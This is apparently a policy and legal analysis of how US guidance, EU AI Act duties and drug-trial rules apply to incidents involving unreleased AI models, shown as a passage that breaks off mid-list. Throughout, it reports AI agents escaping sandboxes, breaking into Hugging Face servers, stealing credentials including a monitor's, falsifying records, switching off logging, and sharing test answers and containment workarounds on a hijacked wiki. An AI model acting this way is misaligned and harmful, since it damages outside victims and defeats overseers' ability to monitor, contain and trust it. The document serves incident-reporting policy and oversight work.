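The longest part of the guidance covers preparation before an incident. Developers should give an agent only the access its task requires, tell it clearly what is off limits, and route any network traffic through a monitored gateway, ideally one that allows only approved addresses. Where possible, they should run agents on single-use infrastructure and prevent them from communicating except through intended channels. This last restriction is meant to close channels like the shared internal service that OpenAI's agents had used to leave one another messages.

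The agencies want developers to assume that agents will frequently find and exploit mistakes in the setup. They single out any way an agent could copy model weights or run a model unmonitored. They also want developers to write a policy that links defined scenarios to planned responses, automate its enforcement, and be able to stop an agent quickly. Before the company relies on these controls, both people and AI systems should test them by attacking them, but the agencies want AI attackers used only if they could not harm critical systems when they stray from the task.

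Under the second practice, developers should run drills, bring in independent auditors, and open a channel for outsiders to report incidents. Such a channel helps victims only once they know which developer to contact, and Hugging Face at first did not know whose model had attacked it.

*Detect.* Federal agencies recommend that developers monitor for unexpected activity and check that the monitors work. The agencies caution against relying solely on AI systems for this, according to *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026). Following that advice would require a real change in practice. Chris Painter, METR's president, told Congress in October that frontier companies rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor models under test, because people can't read so much data.

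*Respond.* After an incident, developers should collect and keep evidence, work out what happened, and shut down the unwanted activity. Hoefer notes that the guidance calls for tamper-resistant logs, a root-cause analysis and an after-action report. In the Hugging Face case, agents had falsified parts of some records, which shows why such logs are needed.

*Recover.* Before restarting an agent, developers should verify and strengthen its containment. OpenAI's fixes in early July held for only a day. Johnson adds that the agencies want executives to be personally involved in decisions to pause or restart an agent, after staff have explained the risks to them.

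The last three practices are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. According to Hoefer, the guidance creates channels for reporting near-misses as well as incidents to NIST, the NSA and CISA. This is the most useful feature of the federal approach for pre-release incidents. In May, two months before the attack, OpenAI staff saw agents get around network restrictions. Under these practices, that alone would have been a reason to contact the government.

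The NSA "strongly" encourages developers to adopt the practices, but nothing happens to a developer that ignores them. The government also hasn't settled which agency does what. CISA helped write the guidance and receives reports under it, but is not on the Super Intelligence Force, as Geller pointed out in *As the White House touts its AI task force* (2026). Michael's process may use the same channels or replace them. NIST plans more work on sharing incident information and on who is responsible for what, according to its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026).

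### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, AI company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Its commitments are voluntary, though Trump has called them "morally binding". Emergent reports that the accord endorses independent audits and precautions against cyber, biological and chemical threats.

*CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that the White House set up the Super Intelligence Force to put the Accord into practice with six frontier developers. Emergent adds that the administration is developing shared industry standards with the original signers, and Clayton has indicated that more companies could join later.

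An audit could lead to an incident report. An auditor who examines how a company contains its models may find a sandbox escape that the company overlooked or kept quiet. The shared standards could specify whom the auditor must tell, which would determine whether the government learns of the escape. They could also require companies to log near-misses, which would give auditors more to examine.

Clayton may also let the industry set up its own body to write safety and security standards, according to Daws. American stockbrokers work under such a body, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which can demand reports from its members and fine them. Its power depends on federal law, which in practice makes most brokers join and puts the body under a regulator's supervision. Without similar legislation, an AI body could discipline only companies that chose to join, and those companies could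 leave.

### Cybersecurity rules that do bind

Some federal rules on cyber incidents are legally binding and could cover a few events before a model's release. Since December 2023, the Securities and Exchange Commission has required public companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material (important to investors). The rule applies to Meta and Google's parent company, and would apply to Anthropic if it completes the stock market listing it filed for in October.

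This rule covers incidents that jeopardise a company's own systems or data, so the theft of an unreleased model's weights could qualify even if nobody was hurt. In this respect the rule is broader than the state incident duties. It would not normally cover a company's model breaking into another company's systems. The disclosure is also written for investors, so it need not explain how a model behaved.

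A broader rule, under the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, is still unfinished. It will require operators of critical infrastructure to report a substantial cyber incident within 72 hours and a ransom payment within 24 hours, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). CISA missed its September target for finalizing the rule, which was still awaiting White House review on November 10 (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*).

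Even if the final rule covers some AI developers, it would place the duty to report on the victim of an incident. In a case like the July break-in, the company whose systems the agents entered would have to report, if the rule covered that company. It may not know that an AI model was responsible, let alone which one. The developer might have to report its agents' takeover of its own internal service, but only if CISA treats a company's own software as an intruder.

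### Bills in Congress

Congress has not enacted a general duty to report AI incidents. Bills that would create federal duties for frontier developers, including the FRONTIER Act, will lapse and need to be reintroduced if they don't become law before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

Whether such a bill covers incidents before release depends on what triggers its duties. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would set strict conditions on release but not cover incidents before it. The Act would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10^26 operations and bar developers from deploying a model unless they took part. Developers would have to hand over code, weights and training details on request, with penalties of at least $1 million a day.

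That would give officials far more access than they have now, including to models not yet on sale, but they would have to know what to ask for. Suppose a model escapes its sandbox in March and the developer submits it for testing in June. The department could demand the March records but would have no particular reason to, because the bill mainly requires developers to take part in testing and answer requests, not to report an escape unprompted. If the developer abandoned the model in April, the bar on deployment would put no pressure on the developer.

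### What government testing reveals

The government already tests some models before release under agreements with their developers. In August 2024, the US AI Safety Institute, then part of NIST, announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. Its successor, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, now shares this work with the NSA. Emergent reports that the testing is voluntary and based on a June 2026 executive order.

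Such tests can show a model's abilities and how well its safeguards work. They can also cause an incident that officials witness, as the British government's test of Mythos 5 did.

Testers learn much less about what happened inside the company before the model reached them. They usually receive one version of the model and run it on their own tasks in their own environment. If an earlier version had disabled a monitoring system, the version they receive might still behave perfectly, and its test scores would not show the incident. Voluntary testers also have no right to search the developer's logs.

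Another gap is that agreements about major new models before release do not clearly cover a research model that a company never plans to release, such as OpenAI's prototype. OpenAI's testing agreement with the government dated from 2024, but the company's chronology of the weeks before the attack includes no notice to a federal agency.

The tests also cannot show how common incidents are. Johnson reports that many researchers at frontier companies think hundreds or thousands of similar sandbox escapes may have occurred over the summer. A government laboratory that tests a few models for a few weeks each could not confirm or refute that, because any evidence would be in the companies' records.

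## When do EU duties reach a model that is not yet on the market?

The European Union, unlike the United States, has a binding law on general-purpose AI models, the AI Act. Some of its duties begin during training or earlier, even though the Act seems to apply only after a developer places a model on the market, the EU term for first making a product available in the Union. Lawyers disagree about how the Act applies to models that a company uses itself without releasing them.

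The most demanding duties apply to general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model is in this category if training it took more than 10^25 computing operations. This threshold is a tenth of California's, so a frontier model under California's law would almost certainly qualify.

### The apparent rule

Article 2 of the Act covers companies that place general-purpose AI models on the Union market, wherever those companies are based. Placing a model on the market means first making it available there (European Union, 2024), which means supplying it for distribution or use "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not anyone pays. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) list typical examples, such as offering a model as a download or inside a chatbot.

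Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act exempts "any research, testing or development activity" before a developer places a model on the market or puts it into service. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. If these were the only relevant provisions, a model being tested in a sandbox would be outside the Act.

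Article 2(8) has an exception for testing in real-world conditions, but it probably doesn't cover sandbox escapes. The phrase refers to planned, temporary trials of a system outside a laboratory or simulation, to check that it meets the Act's requirements. A cyber test with deliberate access to the live internet comes closer to that description than an unplanned escape does.

### Notification before training starts

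Article 52 requires a provider to notify the Commission when its model meets the systemic-risk threshold, or when the provider learns that it will. The notice is due "without delay and in any event within two weeks". Because developers reserve chips well in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before the main pretraining run begins. If the estimate exceeds the threshold, the two weeks start then.

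For a frontier model the estimate is rarely close. Suppose a company reserves 50,000 chips for 90 days. Each chip can perform 10^15 operations per second, and the company expects to achieve 40% of that speed:

- Operations per second: 50,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 2 × 10^19
- Seconds in 90 days: about 7.8 million
- Total: about 1.6 × 10^26 operations

The run would pass the EU threshold on its sixth day and California's after about eight weeks. The Commission accepts estimates within 30% of the true figure, but the run's total is 16 times the EU threshold, so an error of that size would not bring the estimate below it.

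The notice must include the estimate and the developer's method for reaching it. It need not describe the model's behaviour, but officials learn from it that the model exists, perhaps months before release. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, warn that regulators can't request information about internal models they have never heard of. Notification partly solves this problem.

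A developer may argue in its notice that the model poses no systemic risk, but its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. The Commission won't accept planned safeguards as a reason to exempt a model. If a developer fails to notify, the Commission can itself classify the model and fine the developer.

### When a model's lifecycle begins

Providers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce those risks throughout a model's lifecycle. In the Commission's view, the lifecycle begins at the start of the main pretraining run. The Commission treats anything the same developer later builds from that run, before or after release, as the same model.

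An early snapshot and a "helpful only" version would therefore count as the same model as the public release. The rule could also cover a prototype that the company never meant to sell. If OpenAI built the prototype involved in the Hugging Face break-in from the same pretraining run as a model already on sale in Europe, the Commission could treat the two as one model.

These early duties are harder to reconcile with Article 2(8). If the Act doesn't apply to development before release, it is unclear how a developer can have duties during training. The most sensible answer is that the early duties bind a company that intends to release the model in the Union. Article 52 refers to a threshold that a model *will* meet, which would make little sense if the notice could wait until release. The guidelines also refer to developers that train a model "with a view to placing it on the market".

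That answer leaves a gap for a model that has its own pretraining run and that the developer never plans to sell. The developer could argue that it isn't the model's provider, because the Act defines a provider as someone who places a model on the market. The guidelines don't bind developers or courts, although the Commission will base its enforcement on them. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative answer.

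### What the Code of Practice adds before release

Companies that sign the safety chapter of the Code of Practice accept more specific commitments. They must write a safety and security framework, which describes in general terms how they assess and reduce systemic risks. They must have it ready within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release.

Signatories also agree to evaluate a model throughout its lifecycle. Kwon and Casper explain that signatories must do so when measures such as the amount of computing used in training or the model's access to tools cross set thresholds. A company that gives an unreleased model access to its code repository might therefore have to evaluate it again. Signatories must also protect the model and the infrastructure it runs on from cyberattack throughout the lifecycle.

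The Code also lets signatories proceed with a model's development, release or use only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, and it defines use to include use by the signatory itself. This commitment is the most directly relevant to internal use, but each company defines its own risk levels and decides what is acceptable. Kwon and Casper note that a developer could describe its internal environment as low-risk and apply weaker safeguards there.

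The Code requires a detailed risk report only when a company places a model on the market. Kwon and Casper therefore conclude that when a model stays inside the company, the European AI Office mainly receives the general framework and any serious incident reports. Officials would know the company's procedures but not what the model can do.

All of these commitments concern models that the Act already covers. The Code can't bring a model within the Act's scope.

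### A company's use of its own model

The Act treats AI models and AI systems differently. A system combines a model with the components that let it act, such as an interface, tools and permissions. The Act covers a system once its developer places it on the market or puts it into service. Putting it into service includes supplying it "for own use in the Union for its intended purpose". For general-purpose models, Article 2 mentions only placing on the market. A coding agent that a company builds for its own staff is therefore easier to bring under the Act than the model inside it.

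Recital 97 connects the two. Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs at the front of an EU law, and courts use them to interpret its articles. Four sentences in the European Union's text of this recital bear on internal use:

- If a provider builds its own model into its own system and puts the system into service, the model should count as placed on the market.
- The duties for models do not apply to purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.
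- Models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations".
- The definition of a general-purpose model does not cover models used, before they reach the market, only for research, development and prototyping.

The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, treats the third sentence as a limit on the exception for internal processes, so a model with systemic risk can't benefit from that exception. The 2025 guidelines are less clear. They repeat the rule about a provider's own system, but their examples count internal use as placing on the market only if the use is essential to a product or service, or affects people's rights.

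A frontier developer might meet even that narrower test. Kwon and Casper cite a report by Anthropic's chief executive that AI generated about 90% of the company's internal code. If an unreleased model writes much of the code behind a commercial product, its developer would struggle to argue that this use isn't essential to the product.

### The case for covering internal use

The fullest legal analysis is *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* by Pistillo (2025) of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception. Pistillo considers two ways to bring an internal model under the Act.

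One argument is that "placing on the market" can be read broadly enough to include supplying a model for use in the developer's own business. Pistillo doubts this because it strains the ordinary meaning of the phrase and removes most of the difference between placing on the market and putting into service.

Pistillo finds the other argument more persuasive. A bare model can't do much work, so a company that wants to use one will normally build it into a system with tools and access to the company's code. Once staff start using that system in the Union, the company has put it into service, and under recital 97 the model counts as placed on the market. He adds that it would be odd if the Act covered internal systems built on weaker, specialised models but not those built on the most capable ones, as the opposite view implies.

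On this reading, Article 2(8) excludes only the work that comes before any use, internal or external. A model being tested in a sandbox could be outside the Act one day and covered by it the next, when engineers start using the model. The boundary matters because most of the known break-ins of 2026 happened during tests. But testing and internal use often overlap, as they did for Claude Mythos Preview. A developer that has already put a model into service for its staff can't easily describe a later test as work that came before any use.

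Pistillo also considers Article 2(6), which exempts models and systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research and development. He argues that this exemption is narrow, because recital 25 treats product-oriented research separately. Calling a model a "research prototype" would therefore not be enough to exempt it. A small model that researchers train to deceive, so that they can study deception, would probably qualify, but one that speeds up training of the company's next commercial product would not.

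Pistillo draws on EU chemicals law, which distinguishes scientific from product-oriented research by scale and purpose. He admits that the comparison is imperfect because some pure science, such as the Large Hadron Collider, is done at enormous scale, and a general discovery about AI may later improve a product.

Where the company uses the model also matters. "Own use in the Union" clearly fits a company whose staff in Dublin use an internal coding agent. If only staff in California use it, the company has a better argument that it has put nothing into service in the Union. That argument might fail if the Dublin office relies on the agent's work, because the Act also covers systems whose output is used in the Union.

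Kwon and Casper largely follow Pistillo on scope and conclude that the Act would cover most general-purpose models in operational use inside a company. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with their claim that internal models escape the detailed risk report. If a model counts as placed on the market when staff start using it, the report should be due then. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, also warns companies not to assume that an internal model is out of scope.

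### The case against

In Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the law of unreleased models, Zhang Ying argues that the duties for general-purpose models apply only once a model is placed on the market. She bases this on the Act's definitions of a general-purpose model, a provider and placing on the market, each of which depends on market placement in some way. She sees this as a gap left by legislators who had finished models in mind.

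The text supports this reading more directly. The legislators wrote "putting into service" for systems but left it out for models, and Pistillo's stronger argument relies on a recital to cover models. EU courts don't let a recital override an article. Pistillo uses this rule to reject a broader research exemption suggested by another recital, and a developer could use it against his own argument.

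The best reply is that recital 97 explains what "placing on the market" means, which a recital can properly do. The recital also says that models with systemic risk should "always" be subject to the relevant duties, which fits poorly with a reading that leaves out the most capable models. The case for coverage seems somewhat stronger for a frontier model that staff in the Union routinely use, but it is much weaker for a prototype that a company only tests and never intends to release.

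### One model from training to release

The following example uses an invented developer that is based in California, has an office in Dublin and has signed the Code. The developer plans to release its new model in Europe, and the model's training run is the one in the calculation above.

| Date in 2027 | What the developer does | Duty | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 4 | Estimates that training will take 1.6 × 10^26 operations | Notify the Commission by January 18 | Article 52 and the Commission's guidelines |
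| February 1 | Starts pretraining | Assess and reduce systemic risks from now on, and protect the model from theft and attack | Article 55 and the guidelines on the lifecycle |
| February 15 | Continues pretraining | Have a safety framework ready, four weeks after a notice sent on January 18 | Code of Practice |
| February to May | Finishes pretraining and begins post-training | Evaluate the model at set points, and continue only if the risks are acceptable | Code of Practice |
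| May | Tests the model in a sandbox | The same continuing duties, though the developer could cite the exclusion for testing | Article 55 and the Code, against Article 2(8) |
| June 1 | Gives staff in both offices a coding agent built on the model | Disputed: all duties for a model on the market, according to Pistillo's argument; nothing new, according to Huxiu's | Article 3(11) and recital 97 |
| September 1 | Releases the model in Europe | Technical documentation, a copyright policy, a public summary of the training data and the detailed risk report | Article 53 and the Code of Practice |

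The dispute affects the three months from June 1. Suppose the agent switches off a logging system in July. If internal use counts as placing on the market, the AI Office should already have a detailed report on the model and could compare the episode with what the company had said about its safeguards. Otherwise, the office might have only a computing estimate from January and a general framework that doesn't describe this model.

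If the company cancelled the release in August, then under the narrower reading it would never have become the model's provider. It could argue that its earlier duties had depended on its plan to release the model, which it had since dropped. The Commission could reply that those duties had applied for as long as the plan existed.

### What the AI Office can enforce

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025. WSGR's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a law firm's alert, confirms that the Commission's powers to enforce them took effect only on August 2, 2026. The Commission exercises these powers through the AI Office.

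*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three powers of increasing strength. Article 91 lets the office demand documents and information. If these are insufficient, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts, who can get access to the source code. Article 93 lets it require the developer to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

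Ordering a company to withdraw or recall a model achieves nothing if the model isn't on the market. An order to reduce a risk could be more useful, for example by requiring the company to limit what an internal agent can do. The company could challenge that order by arguing that the Act doesn't cover the model, and the Court of Justice might then have to decide whether it does.

The office has few people for this work. It had 145 staff in July, including 38 on its AI safety team and 34 on regulation and compliance (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The Commission has asked for 38 more staff, subject to the 2027 budget.

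The digital omnibus, a package of amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025, did not delay these powers. Christoph said in May, during the final negotiations, that it would postpone duties for high-risk AI systems, in some cases until December 2027. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the package also bans, from December 2, 2026, AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual sexual images. Neither change affects when duties reach an unreleased model.

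The proposal could also affect who supervises internal use, because it would give the AI Office exclusive authority over systems that a developer builds on its own general-purpose model. A frontier developer's in-house coding agent is such a system, so the AI Office would supervise both the agent and its underlying model.

The office has already started to use its new powers. Huxiu reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, confirmed on August 29 that the office had sent information requests to more than 30 providers. In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the summer's break-ins. According to Herbosch's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026), OpenAI had already told the AI Office about the Hugging Face case. But Bot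 Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the office found the two companies' voluntary documents insufficient. Its requests covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these cases, as Constantin (2026) also reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'*. The office's requests don't settle the dispute, because both companies sell models in Europe. The office therefore has grounds to ask about their security even if the Act doesn't cover every model involved in the break-ins.

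## Would EU rules require a report of an incident in testing?

When the AI Act covers a model, its provider must report any "serious incident", which the Act defines by the resulting harm. OpenAI probably had to report the Hugging Face break-in, because one of the two models involved was already on sale and OpenAI had signed the Code of Practice, which sets a deadline for reporting cyberattacks. The duty would have been much less certain if only an unreleased model had been involved, or if OpenAI had not signed.

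### A definition based on harm

Article 55(1)(c) applies to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. They must track and document serious incidents and report them, along with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office "without undue delay", according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Where appropriate, they must also report them to national authorities.

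Article 3(49) counts an "incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" as serious if it causes one of these harms, even indirectly:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined. The definition sets no minimum number of victims or amount of damage. But a sandbox escape or an act of deception counts only if one of the listed harms follows.

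The definition refers to AI systems, but the duty falls on providers of models. This mismatch matters little for most incidents in testing, because a model needs tools to break into anything, and a model with tools is a system. The Code of Practice addresses the mismatch by making the duty depend on whether the "involvement" of a provider's model directly or indirectly led to the harm. The mismatch matters more for theft, since a thief can copy a model's weights without any AI system malfunctioning.

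Recital 115 of the EU AI Act refers to serious incidents caused by the "development or use" of a model. This suggests legislators expected some incidents before release, but a recital can't override the Act's exemption for testing before a model reaches the market.

There is little official guidance on the definition. The European Commission (2025) drafted guidance on serious incidents for high-risk AI systems, a separate category under the Act, and expressly excluded Article 55(1)(c). The Code is therefore the most detailed text for providers of general-purpose models.

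### The Code's deadlines

The Code's incident commitment, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, sets a different deadline for each class of harm.

| What the model's involvement led to | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the exfiltration of model weights | 5 days |
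| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

Each period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved in the incident. It is enough for the company to suspect, with reasonable likelihood, that its model caused the harm. The deadlines allow for "exceptional circumstances", which the Code does not define.

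The initial report must cover the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model involved, the evidence of its involvement, the company's response, and any action it recommends to the authorities. If the company doesn't yet know something, it must record that. A root-cause analysis can follow. The company must send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. It must keep its records for at least five years.

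The "chain of events" could be the most revealing item. In the Hugging Face case, a full account of what directly or indirectly led to the attack would have included the forbidden internet access that OpenAI's staff saw in May.

The Code defines exfiltration as access to, or transfer of, a model's weights or associated assets from secure storage by "the model itself and/or an unauthorised actor". The definition therefore covers both a contractor who sells the weights and a model that copies itself out, even if nobody runs the copy.

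Cybersecurity breaches fit awkwardly with the Act, because Article 3(49) does not list them among the harms. The Code's glossary gives the Act's definitions priority over its own wording, so a company could argue that the five-day deadline applies only to a breach that also causes one of the Act's harms. The deadline would then have little purpose, since a company whose model weights had been stolen could wait to report the theft until somebody used them to do damage. The Code also lists a serious breach, alongside death and disruption, as a result that is reportable in itself. A signatory would be unwise to rely on the narrow reading, but a court deciding what Article 55 alone requires might accept it.

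### Was the Hugging Face break-in a serious incident?

A company that has signed the Code would fairly clearly have to report this incident. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's live servers, took full control of at least one, obtained credentials and downloaded four private code repositories, according to TNW's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. This was a cyberattack in the ordinary sense, and it is hard to argue it was not serious.

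Under the Act alone, the case for requiring a report is weaker. Nobody was hurt, so the most plausible category is serious harm to property. The Commission's draft guidance is for high-risk systems, so it applies here only by analogy. According to Taylor Wessing (2025), it lists the significance of the damaged property and the permanence of the damage as factors. Hugging Face could rebuild its servers and replace its credentials, which suggests that the damage was temporary, but nobody can make copied private code secret again. The text does not settle whether a loss of secrecy is harm to property.

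If the agents had also read personal data, the break-in might have infringed data protection law, which protects a fundamental right in the EU. That could have made it a serious incident even without damage to property.

### Does the duty attach only to the public model?

GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale, but OpenAI has said that the research prototype, which it never planned to release, was the main driver of the attack. TNW therefore warns that Europe's reporting rules may not cover the prototype.

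Sol's part in the attack is probably enough to trigger the duty. The Code requires only that the involvement of the model on the market directly or indirectly led to the breach, so the model need not be the main cause. The Code's definition of a model also includes versions with few or no safeguards. This weakens an objection OpenAI could raise, that it was testing Sol without the usual safeguards and that nobody could buy that version. The Act's exemption for testing before release no longer covers Sol.

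A report about Sol would also have had to cover the prototype, because OpenAI could not have described the chain of events honestly without it. So in this case the AI Office could learn about the unreleased model even if the reporting duty applied only to the public one.

If the prototype had acted alone, OpenAI could have argued that it had no duty to report, because lawyers disagree about when an unreleased model counts as on the market. The Commission's best reply would be that the prototype shared a pretraining run with a public model, but OpenAI has not published enough to check whether it did.

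Experts disagree about whether the incident is reportable. Herbosch and Hannes Bastians think it is but warn that future ones may not be. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* (2026), Anselm Küsters of the think tank cep says he thinks the exemption for testing probably puts it outside the reporting rules. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly" does not apply to development and testing, and that its drafters never envisaged agents escaping from tests. Küsters's and Scannell's arguments are strong for the prototype but do not deal with Sol.

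OpenAI seems to have met the Code's deadline. It linked its models to the attack on July 20, so an initial report was due by July 25. On July 31, Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had each told them about their incidents before the public knew (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). OpenAI went public on July 21, so it must have told the Commission by then.

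Anthropic's timing is less clear. It had found its first three break-ins by July 24 and published them on July 30, so a briefing the day before publication would have just met the deadline.

### What the Commission has said

An anonymous Commission official told Euronews in October that "We won't enforce in the testing phase", but said the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), the Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the attack affected customers in the EU.

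This approach would let the Commission act even if an unreleased model had attacked Hugging Face alone. But its legal basis is doubtful, because an agent that breaks into a server has not been supplied to anyone, so the break-in does not place the model on the market. The approach also makes coverage depend on whom the model attacks. If OpenAI's agents had attacked a company with no European business, the official's condition would not have been met, even though the attack would have revealed the same danger.

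The Commission has dealt with two other OpenAI incidents, both less severe. In one, agents took over DSEwiki, a German-language site for programmers, in the spring. They left about 18,000 messages there, sharing test answers and ways around the restrictions meant to contain them, according to The Star's *EU probing OpenAI agents' takeover of German site* (2026). On September 7 the Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report. Its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said that "incident reports are not just a tick-box" and that companies must be precise about the measures they plan to take, according to Reuters' *OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked German website, Commission says*.

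Regnier would not say when the report had arrived. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* identifies this as the crucial detail. Reuters had found that OpenAI's leaders knew about the takeover weeks before the company publicly acknowledged it on September 5. If the Code's deadlines applied and OpenAI reported only after the takeover became public, the report was probably late.

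The other incident involved RubyGems, a public software registry. Independent researchers said OpenAI's agents targeted it in May and tried to exploit a newly discovered flaw. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the attempt. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported on September 18 that a Commission spokesperson had confirmed that the AI Office knew about the case but had received no formal report.

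Euractiv's article presents this as a failure to follow EU rules, but notes that the law does not make clear how severe an incident must be to require a report. On the public evidence, the RubyGems case looks more like an attempted breach than a serious one, so OpenAI may not have had to report it. The article also states that OpenAI did not report the German case, which conflicts with Regnier's confirmation 11 days earlier. Regnier's on-the-record statement is the better evidence.

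These statements don't make clear which legal category the Commission applied. It has accepted a report about a website takeover with no proven damage, but a company may report more than the law requires. Constantin reports that the Commission's recent questions to developers go beyond any one incident and include whether companies run their models in environments that the models can't break out of. The Commission's independent scientific advisers have raised concerns that many incidents may go unreported.

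### If the incident stays inside the developer's network

OpenAI's agents also attacked OpenAI itself. They read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised an alert about the agents, and gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure. Suppose they had stopped there and never reached Hugging Face.

The Code does not require an outside victim. Its main example of a breach is exfiltration of model weights, which normally starts inside the developer's own network. An agent with administrator access and hundreds of stolen secrets has arguably caused a serious breach, so a signatory should report the breach within five days if the Act covers the model. If OpenAI had recognised on July 5 that its own models had taken over an internal service, a report would have been due by July 10, the day before the main attack began.

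The Act's own definition is less clear. It does not specify whose property must suffer serious harm, so damage to the developer's systems could count, but it is unclear whether access alone is damage. The Commission also seems unlikely to pursue such a case, since the anonymous official said a model would have to escape and affect the EU market.

An incident that causes none of the listed harms, such as a model switching off its own logs to save time, would almost certainly go unreported. The Code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. It requires data on near misses only as part of a report on a related serious incident, so a near miss alone does not require a report.

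Among internal events, the Code most clearly covers the theft of an unreleased model's weights. But the company must still be subject to the Act, which is easiest to show when it plans to sell the model in Europe.

California's law is clearer than the EU rules about which models it covers, because its duty to report includes unreleased ones, but it applies to far fewer events. OpenAI probably did not have to report the Hugging Face break-in under California's law, which requires a report of stolen weights only if someone dies or is injured. A signatory of the EU Code would have to report either event within five days if the Act covered the model.

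### Companies that have not signed the Code

Article 55 binds every provider of a model with systemic risk, whether or not it has signed the Code of Practice. A company that hasn't signed can show compliance by other suitable means, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). It must still report serious incidents without undue delay, but it has not accepted the Code's fixed deadlines or its separate class for cybersecurity breaches.

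Meta has not signed the Code, and one of its models entered another company's systems during a test. If the Act covered that model, Meta's duty to report would depend on whether the break-in caused one of the harms in Article 3(49). Meta could argue that unauthorised access without lasting damage does not qualify, and the Commission could not hold Meta to the Code's commitments in response. The Commission could still use the Code's five-day deadline as a guide to what counts as undue delay. It is unclear whether Meta told the AI Office about the incident.

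A company that hasn't signed the Code can still use the form that the Commission published for these reports in November 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents* describes it as a way to show compliance with Article 55(1)(c), and the form's fields follow the Code's list of required information. The form may help a company decide what to include, but the company can't use it to determine whether unauthorised access alone is a serious incident under the Act.

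## How does drug regulation handle harm found before approval, and does it transfer to AI?

For decades, US drug companies have had to report harm found before approval. Their duty covers more than the AI laws do. A single unexpected hospital admission or a result in rats can require a report. Much of that duty would suit AI, but it depends on permits, agreed expectations and emergency powers that AI regulation mostly lacks. Also, when officials audited a sample of the drug reports, they found most of them uninformative.

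### Permission comes first

A company that wants to try a new drug on people must first send an investigational new drug application, or IND, to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Investigational New Drug Application* calls the company the sponsor and the people who run the trial investigators. The application sets out the plan for each study, and the trial may begin after 30 days if the FDA hasn't objected. The sponsor may not sell the drug while it is investigational.

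Phase 1 drug trials generally involve 20 to 80 people, phase 2 trials no more than several hundred, and phase 3 trials up to several thousand. When something goes wrong, the FDA already knows what the drug is, roughly how many people are taking it and who is responsible for them.

This system doesn't cover research without human subjects. A drug intended only for tests in test tubes or laboratory animals doesn't need an IND, so a company that finds that its compound poisons rats and abandons it has nothing to report under these rules.

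### What a sponsor must report

The Code of Federal Regulations' *IND safety reporting* requires a sponsor to send the FDA an IND safety report about any reaction that is "serious", "unexpected" and "suspected", each of which has a legal definition.

- *Serious* means that the event results in death, an immediate risk of death, a new or longer hospital stay, lasting or significant incapacity, or a birth defect. An event that needs treatment to prevent one of these outcomes can also count.
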